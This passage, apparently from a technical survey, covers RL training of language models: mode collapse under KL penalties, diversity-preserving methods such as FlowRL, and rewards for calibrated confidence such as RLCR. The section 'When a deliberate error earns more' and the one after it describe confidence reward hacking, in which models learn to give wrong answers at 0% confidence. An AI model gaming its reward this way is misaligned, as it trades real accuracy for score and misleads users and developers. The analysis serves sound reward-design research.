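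An entropy bonus also spreads probability over wrong outputs. Suppose a question has ten correct outputs and a million wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and 0. With a bonus weight of η = 0.1, each correct output is about 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one, yet the policy is correct only 18% of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that such a bonus gave small and inconsistent gains, and proposes penalising uneven probabilities only among the correct outputs.

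### Why "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" mislead

Many papers attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, *reverse KL*, averages over the policy's outputs, while *forward KL* averages over the reference model's outputs. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and the labels fit the standard example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both.

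GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the bell curve being too simple to represent both peaks. A flexible model can represent both, and either divergence is then smallest when the model equals the target. The optimal model therefore depends on the target distribution, which in turn depends on the rewards, the reference model, β and the type of penalty.

With a forward penalty, they show that the best policy is

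β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1. (This assumes that the reference model can produce an output with the highest reward.) Maximising this objective isn't the same as minimising forward KL towards any fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may have used an estimate of the forward penalty by accident.

Suppose the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 to two correct answers and 0.2 to a wrong answer, which gets zero reward. The table shows the probability of the second correct answer under the best policy.

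| β | Reverse KL, rewards 1 and 1 | Reverse KL, rewards 1 and 0.9 | Forward KL, rewards 1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.375 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.003 |

The forward penalty is gentler at small β, but it still concentrates the policy on the answer with the higher reward. When answers have equal rewards, it also preserves the ratios of their probabilities under the reference model.

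β also decides how much extra reward an output needs to overcome a low reference probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one peak has reward 0.75 and the other has reward 1 but a lower reference probability, with log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two peaks are equally likely under the best policy only when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value the policy favours the familiar peak, and below it the better one.

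### Raising the reward of unlikely right answers

The same calculation suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for a good output, and take as an anchor the good output z with the highest reference probability. Every good output y then gets the reward

R(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

while the other outputs keep their original rewards. The extra term exactly cancels the reference model's preferences, so all good outputs are equally likely under the best policy. In the table's example with equal rewards, the second right answer needs a bonus of only 0.51β, or about 0.0005 when β is 0.001.

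In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. With the altered reward, many runs came close to an even split. Under the formula for the best policy, ordinary training would preserve the original ratio, so some of the collapse probably came from the training process rather than the optimum.

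The evidence is weaker for chat models answering open-ended questions. A reward model not used in training scored GRPO's answers 1.32 on average. The altered reward raised this to 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward penalty (standard errors about 0.1). The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14 and 4.62, respectively (standard errors about 0.25), but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In a molecule design task, the altered reward raised the number of different high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, while broader measures of structural variety stayed about the same or fell slightly.

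The method equalises probability across texts rather than answers, so if a model can express one right answer in 35 ways and another in 7, the first still gets five times the probability of the second.

### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues group together all the outputs that lead to the same outcome. They divide each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, and treat this probability as a constant when they compute the update. In their idealised model, which has one adjustable number for each outcome, the update to outcome i's number is

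rᵢ − pᵢ·Σ r.

This is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/Σ r, so the policy settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards.

Dividing each reward by the probability of the sampled outcome gives the same update as maximising Σ rᵢ·log pᵢ, which is the log score on data in which outcome i occurs in proportion to rᵢ. This objective is concave in the probabilities, whereas expected reward is linear. In the rain forecast, the average rewards for "rain" and "dry" are 0.7 and 0.3, so a policy trained this way would settle at 70% "rain".

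For other rewards, proportionality is a less natural aim because it depends on where the reward scale places zero. Under proportionality, two answers with rewards of 1 and 2 get one third and two thirds of the probability. Adding 10 to both rewards makes the split almost even, although it doesn't affect ordinary reward maximisation.

In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples, then run GRPO on the scaled rewards. This undercorrects for rare outcomes. An outcome with a 5% probability should have its reward multiplied by 20, but any outcome that appears in a group of eight samples has an observed frequency of at least 1/8, so the multiplier can't exceed 8.

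One test of the method used a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Even with an entropy bonus, GRPO came to choose the first destination nearly every time. The scaled version kept visiting both at similar rates, but it used only a few of the paths to each.

A harder test used Gemma-3 4B, another small language model, and HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers. The reward was 1 for any valid answer. The table shows the percentage of the valid answers that each trained model found by repeated sampling. FlowRL is another method for preserving variety.

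| Training method | Causal graphs | 3D block structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| GRPO with scaled rewards | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but the puzzles are small enough to list every valid answer, which can't be done for an essay, and to recognise repeats automatically. Group size also mattered, as groups of four recovered only 17.6% on the causal graphs, barely more than GRPO.

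The molecule results are harder to trust because the standard method, REINVENT, was an unusually weak baseline. On a task that restricts the chemical reactions allowed, training with the scaled rewards found 1,478 good molecules and REINVENT found about one. REINVENT needed more than 5,000 evaluations to find its first hundred molecules in these runs, but only about 1,430 in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests on a task of the same name.

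### Matching a distribution built from rewards

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, borrow from GFlowNets, a family of models designed to sample objects in proportion to a reward. Despite that origin, FlowRL's target is not proportional to reward. It is

π_ref(y)·exp(15·r̂(y)) / Z,

where r̂ is the reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Apart from this rescaling, it is the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1/15. If half of a group is right, r̂ is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so the target multiplies the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Right answers with equal rewards keep the reference model's ratios, which may explain why FlowRL recovered so few answers on HypoSpace.

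Unlike ordinary training, FlowRL minimises the squared difference between the policy's log probability and the target's, using a small extra network to estimate log Z. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO, while a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% and 38.3%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the diversity score of the next best method. But without a correction for samples from an earlier version of the policy, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, so the gains depend on more than the choice of target.

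*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches distributions within each group of samples. It gives each sample a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the sample's reward and α is a constant near 1. It then adds to GRPO's loss the squared differences between these target shares and the shares given by the policy's relative preferences. Li, Li and colleagues justify this by the mode-seeking account of reverse KL that GX-Chen and colleagues reject.

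The main test of the combined method used ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding a short route through many cities. The *quality ratio* compares a model's solution with one from a conventional solver, and counts invalid solutions as zero. On the version with images, the combined method reached 43.1%, against 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On mathematics, it averaged 44.5%, GRPO 42.5% and FlowRL 40.2%, so FlowRL's advantage over GRPO did not hold in this comparison.

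With the matching term alone, the quality ratio was 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO's. The ratio also measures how good the solutions are, not how varied, so these results suggest that the method helps a model search for better solutions, but they are weak evidence that its samples follow a target distribution.

FlowRL and Li and colleagues' method both divide the log probability of an output by its length to keep training stable on long outputs, which changes the target distribution. Under Li and colleagues' matching term with α = 1, a reward gap of 0.5 between two samples becomes a gap of 0.5 in log probability *per token*. For two answers of 400 tokens each, the total gap is 200 rather than 0.5, so the full policy is not proportional to exp(r/α), although Li and colleagues state that it would be.

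### Fewer wrong answers or less variety among right ones

Researchers often use falling entropy as a sign of mode collapse, but entropy can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a policy with accuracy ρ into three parts:

entropy = h(ρ) + ρ·H₊ + (1 − ρ)·H₋.

H₊ is the entropy among right answers, H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) is the entropy of whether an answer is right, which is at most 0.69. In their experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊, since there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose H₊ is 2 and H₋ is 6, and training raises accuracy from 30% to 80% without changing H₊ or H₋. Total entropy falls from 5.4 to 3.3, although the right answers are as varied as before. The same effect may explain why Li and colleagues' policy had lower entropy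 than GRPO's while finding better solutions.

Huang and colleagues do not think a simple shift of probability from wrong answers to right ones accounts for all the lost variety. Such a shift can't lower *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, but other studies have found that training can lower it.

Huang and colleagues attribute part of the loss of entropy to sampling noise. Suppose a policy gives two right answers 50% each, and a random batch moves the split to 60/40, with either answer equally likely to gain. Each answer's average probability is still 50%, but entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673. Repeated updates compound these losses. Huang and colleagues prove, under a concavity condition, that entropy falls on average even if every sample gets the same reward. They observed this in training, even when every reward was −1, which might be expected to spread the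 policy out by discouraging its most common outputs.

One way to preserve variety among right answers is a KL penalty that applies only to the distribution among them. For each right answer in a group, the penalty takes the logarithm of the ratio between its current and reference probabilities, and penalises deviation from the group's average. The policy can therefore make all right answers more likely by the same factor, and wrong answers less likely, without a penalty. In experiments that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on mathematics problems, this penalty allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved a similar amount of variety among right answers. After 20 passes through the training data, models trained without any penalty did well on similar problems, but their pass@k collapsed on a much harder set. The new penalty preserves the reference model's proportions,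 so a right answer that the reference model almost never gave remains rare among the right ones.

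## Rewards that make a model state an honest confidence

Reward maximisation drives a policy towards a single output, but that output can contain a probability. If a model writes "Canberra, 90%", the reward can depend on both the answer and the stated 90%. With a suitable reward, the model scores best by stating the probability it actually assigns to its answer being correct, so it can report how unsure it is even if it writes the same text every time.

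### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, an attempt scores p on average and "I don't know" always scores 0. Any guess with some chance of being right, even a random date for someone's birthday, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

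*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never optimal under grading that rewards only accuracy, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each error, o4-mini would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

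### A charge for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. An attempt then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 makes an error cost 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 makes it cost 3, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. Giving 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives, because subtracting t from these scores and dividing by 1 − t gives the scores above.

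Examiners have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add a statement of the penalty to the question itself, which they call an "open rubric", so that the model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on SimpleQA with four models, including GPT-5. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy grading with no stated rubric, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the method raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

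Telling a model the rules did not make it cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had never answered. Training can address this more directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers on mathematics problems without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

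An answer or an abstention reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below t, just as "rain" or "no rain" revealed only whether the forecaster's probability of rain was above or below 0.5.

### Correctness minus the Brier loss

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ask the model to state its confidence as a number, c. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss of c. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one scores −c².

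In the rain forecast, the expected Brier loss was 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². In general, when the answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence is c = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² increases with p, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. The reward therefore elicits both the mode and its probability. It is the negative of the combined zero-one and Brier loss from the discussion of elicitation complexity, plus a constant.

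The table gives the reward for an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

A stated confidence of zero earns nothing whether or not the answer is right, so it works like an abstention.

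RLCR gives a model less incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the plain correctness reward, each improvement adds 0.1. Even so, a higher chance of a right answer never lowers the expected reward under RLCR.

### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, and filled the space with irrelevant ones. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

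| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37. The model trained on correctness alone seems to have behaved almost like this, since its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR cut the error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

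Calibration error alone makes this result look better than it is, because a model that always said "62%" would also have a calibration error near zero. That model's Brier loss would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR, so the RLCR model could tell its good answers from its bad ones, but only moderately well. Its calibration error of 0.21 on the other question sets is large, though less than half that of the model trained only on correctness.

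The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration on HotpotQA. The RLCR model's calibration error rose only to 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a separate run on mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The second model that predicts confidence did equally well there. Fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR reduced the error to 0.08, but accuracy on unrelated questions dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

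### When a deliberate error earns more

A proper score guarantees honest reports about an event that the forecaster doesn't control. A model that rates its own answer does control the event, because it can choose an answer it knows is wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

Under the Brier loss alone, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability that its answer is right. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.21. The model could get 0, the highest possible reward, by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

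Adding a correctness reward prevents this only if that reward is large enough. Suppose a developer doubles the Brier term to put more emphasis on calibration. An honest model then expects

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is between 0 and one half. On a question where its best answer has a 40% chance of being right, honesty earns −0.08, and a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. The next table gives the expected reward for a best answer and an honest confidence. A deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

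| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness alone | RLCR | Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | Correctness + log score | Brier loss alone, as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

With the log score, a model maximizes its reward by being honest only when its best answer has more than about a 65% chance of being right. Reducing the weight on the log score lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the log score has no lower bound.

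### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the deliberate error "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards rule it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. For smooth rewards, there are three conditions:

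- f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c for every c between 0 and 1. This makes the slope of the expected reward zero at the honest report.
- Neither side of that equation is negative, so more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
- At confidence zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions are the usual ones for a proper score. To see where the third comes from, let G(p) be the expected reward of a model that has probability p of being right and honestly states it. G is convex, as it is for any proper score, so its slope, f(p) − g(p), never decreases. If the slope isn't negative at p = 0, it isn't negative anywhere, so an answer that is more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward.

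If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier loss, a right answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. The model therefore gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly as long as k is at most 1, and RLCR uses k = 1. Damani and colleagues had proved a similar result for any bounded proper score added to a sufficiently large fixed reward for correctness. Tan and colleagues also cover rewards in which the bonus for being right varies with the stated confidence.

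They tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an even smaller model, with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly on their modified version of HotpotQA and on two sets of math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
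| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier loss alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With either proper score alone, the model almost stopped giving right answers. With the doubled Brier term, it lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. A developer might miss this, since overall accuracy can rise during training while accuracy on the hardest questions falls.

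The incentive doesn't determine what the model will learn, though. On hard BigMath problems, which the model got right only about a third of the time, the doubled Brier term barely reduced accuracy. On DeepMath it wiped out accuracy even on easy problems, about half of which the model could have learned to solve. Perhaps the model learned to give up early in training, before its chance of answering correctly had risen above one half.

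Some of these "errors" were answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user may well prefer to a guess. With the doubled Brier term, the model gets a higher expected reward by abstaining whenever its best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. That may be reasonable for a finished model, but it is a poor rule for one still learning.

The log score becomes safe if its weight is small enough and the stated confidence can't get too close to 0. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, which is small enough for confidences above 1/203. Accuracy stayed close to what correctness-only training gave on all four of their datasets.

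### Confidence as a set of decisions to answer or abstain

These conditions have a simple interpretation in terms of abstention thresholds. Imagine that a model takes the same question under every threshold t at once, with the rewards of Kalai and colleagues. By stating confidence c, it chooses to answer wherever t is below c and to abstain wherever t is above c. If threshold t has weight w(t), the total rewards are

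f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer, and

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

A model that is right with probability p maximizes its expected reward by answering at every threshold below p and abstaining at the rest, so it states c = p. A deliberate error can't raise the expected reward, because the model could always have abstained, and a better chance of being right never lowers it at any threshold. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, apart from one constant added for right answers and another, no larger, added for wrong ones. The form is Schervish's bundle of bets applied to the event "my answer is right", with the extra requirement on the constants.

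The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(c) = 2c − c² and g(c) = −c², which is the RLCR reward. He, He and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They multiply the abstention rewards by 1 − t, so a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. The average over all thresholds is then half the RLCR reward.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

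The weights also determine whether overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward more. If every threshold has weight 1, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.7. Overstating it as 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, and understating it as 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. The honest report is still best under both rewards, but a model that can't estimate its chances exactly will do better under the first reward if it errs on the low side.

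Tan and colleagues ordered eight safe rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence, from least to most. The correctness reward comes first because it ignores the stated confidence. The models' average overconfidence mostly fell as the penalty increased. The exception was one model that, on DeepMath, often failed to produce an answer in the required format.

A formally safe reward didn't guarantee accurate answers. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar under all the safe rewards, but on easy DeepMath problems it was only 33% under the reward with equal weights, compared with 53% under correctness alone and 51% under RLCR. This is probably because the equal-weights reward increases less than the other two when the model improves on hard questions. When the chance of being right is 30%, a slight increase in that chance raises the expected reward by 0.36 per unit of probability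 under equal weights, 0.6 under RLCR and 1 under correctness alone.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

One can also train a model to follow a confidence threshold the user states, instead of asking it for its confidence. He et al. put a random threshold between 0 and 0.9 in each training prompt and told the model to answer only if it was at least that confident. An earlier attempt by other researchers had produced a model that abstained about equally often at every threshold. He et al. attribute this failure mainly to how GRPO rescales rewards within a group.

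A second difficulty is that the penalty for an error grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1, so a few prompts with high thresholds can dominate training. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 1 − t limits the penalty without changing the best decision. But when training used this scaling from the start, the model hardly learned to distinguish thresholds, so He and colleagues began with the original rewards and phased in the scaling.

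As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The threshold clearly controlled the model's behavior, but 81% is still below the 90% requested. The biggest gaps were on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 45 for a model that got everything wrong.

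He and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and had them answer whenever the stated confidence reached the threshold t. They compared the methods by a score that gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, averaged over thresholds. RLCR scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 to 0.214) and lower with the larger one (0.236 to 0.261).

The smaller RLCR model also appeared to miss the requested accuracy by more, 9 points on average compared with 1.3. This is probably an artefact, because He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing. A model that met every other target but never answered at the 0.9 threshold would miss by exactly 9 points on average.

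When a model states its confidence, different users can apply their own thresholds to the same answer, while a model that follows thresholds has to process the question again for each one. But the RLCR model that He and colleagues tested stated only round confidences such as 0.7 or 0.8, whereas the threshold-following model responded when the threshold in its prompt changed by a few hundredths.

### Scoring the confidence token directly

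A model's confidence is usually a short piece of text, and reinforcement learning has to sample that text to find out how good it is. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid the sampling. After the model has written its answer and the word "Confidence:", they read off the probability it gives to each of the 101 tokens from 0 to 100. If the model gives token i the probability qᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

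Σ qᵢ·(y − i/100)².

This is the average Brier loss the model would incur if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. When the answer is right with probability p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ·(i/100 − p)². The loss is linear in the qᵢ, so the best policy puts all its probability on the token whose value, i/100, is closest to p. If p is 0.667, the model should always write 67. Concentrating probability on one token destroys information when a model is supposed to simulate a coin, but it is harmless here because the number itself states the confidence.

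The loss always penalises a spread over confidence tokens, just as the Brier-based losses for second-order predictors did, so we can't read that spread as a second-order report.

In experiments by Tan and colleagues, training with the Brier loss alone ruined accuracy. Although ConfTuner also has no correctness term, its loss acts on the confidence token after the model has written the answer. Training can lower the loss by changing the stated number, but it does not directly reward choosing a worse answer.

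Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and measured their calibration error there and on four other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Average of all five before | Average of all five after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The same loss nearly eliminated the error in one model but left most of it in another, even on the kind of question used for training. Strict properness determines where the optimum is, but not how close a model gets to it. Li and colleagues also asked the trained models to state their confidence in words (high, medium or low) instead of percentages. Their answers still separated right from wrong better than those of models trained with competing methods, so the models seem to have learned more than a habit of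 writing lower numbers.

### Several answers, each with a probability

All of these methods elicit one answer and one probability. A doctor may need to know that a patient has a 40% chance of tuberculosis and a 30% chance of pneumonia, but these methods would give only "tuberculosis, 40%". One could run an RLCR model repeatedly and collect its confidence in each different answer it gives. When only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to at most 1. Damani and colleagues found that the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other questions, so the separate reports did not always form a distribution.

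Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list K different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss of the K confidences. An answer that is right with probability pᵢ, honestly stated, contributes

pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K.

With three answers, this is (2pᵢ + pᵢ²)/3. It increases with pᵢ, so the best reply lists the three most likely answers with their true probabilities, and a model can't raise its expected reward by making deliberate errors. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the p² of RLCR.

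The reward elicits the probabilities of the most likely answers but not the whole distribution. Suppose the possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A model that lists three answers reports the first three numbers, and the reader can infer that 0.05 is left over. The model would give the same reply if that 0.05 were divided among a hundred other answers. The reader can recover the whole distribution only by knowing all the possible answers, and only if the model lists all of them or all but one.

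When several answers can be right at the same time, even a complete list of answers and their probabilities doesn't show how often they are right together. Two diagnoses that are each right with probability 0.5 might always occur together or never, and the reward is the same in both cases. To estimate the chance that at least one listed answer is right, Puri and colleagues multiply the individual chances of being wrong and subtract the result from 1. For two diagnoses at 0.5 each, this gives 0.75. The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If they aren't, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

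Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question on three tasks: medical diagnosis from a list of symptoms, HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming problems. They compared it with a model trained by ordinary RLCR and sampled three times per question.

| Task | Right answers per set of three: single-answer training | Right answers per set of three: multi-answer training | Accuracy of the top answer: single-answer training | Accuracy of the top answer: multi-answer training |
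|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

Multi-answer training produced more correct answers on every task. The replies were also much shorter than three separate samples, which tend to repeat the same reasoning. But on the diagnosis task, the accuracy of the top answer fell by 12 percentage points. With the confidence terms removed from both rewards, that accuracy still fell from 50% to 42%.

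A perfect model would still list the most likely answer, so it would lose nothing. But the reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, and Puri and colleagues count the first one as the top answer. The model also has to divide one chain of reasoning among three candidates. Either factor could explain part of the loss. Users who will act on a single diagnosis may be better off with single-answer training.

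In diagnosis, the confidences were accurate, with a calibration error of 0.01 for the top answer. An answer counts as right in this data if it appears on a reference list of plausible conditions, so the confidence is the probability that a condition is on that list. This can be much higher than the probability that the patient has the condition.

On HotpotQA, the same error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model strongly tended to give three confidences that added up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be right. Its lists contained the right answer only 27% of the time, so honest confidences would have added up to 0.27 on average. The reward favours lower confidences in this situation, but according to Puri and colleagues, the model did not sample them often enough during training to learn this.

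## How the training algorithm can shift the elicited probability

Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report has the best score averaged over the possible outcomes. Training instead samples a few reports, scores them against the one outcome that occurred, and uses those scores to estimate how the model should change. If the estimate is biased, training can lead to a different report from the one the scoring rule elicits. GRPO has a well-documented bias of this kind, caused by a step that appears only to rescale the scores.

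### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

In GRPO, an output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean. The original version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, to keep advantages about the same size for every question.

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and a group contains two reports, 0.7 and 0.8. The reward is the negative Brier loss, and both reports are scored against the same outcome.

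| | Wet day | Dry day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reporting 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for reporting 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 0.8 after subtracting the mean | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 0.8 after also dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting the mean leaves the honest report with the highest expected advantage. The mean differs between wet and dry days, but on any one day GRPO subtracts the same number from every reward in the group. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, prove that with n reports in a group, the expected advantage is the true advantage multiplied by (n − 1)/n, because each report's own reward is part of the mean. In a group of four, every expected advantage shrinks by a quarter, so their order doesn't change.

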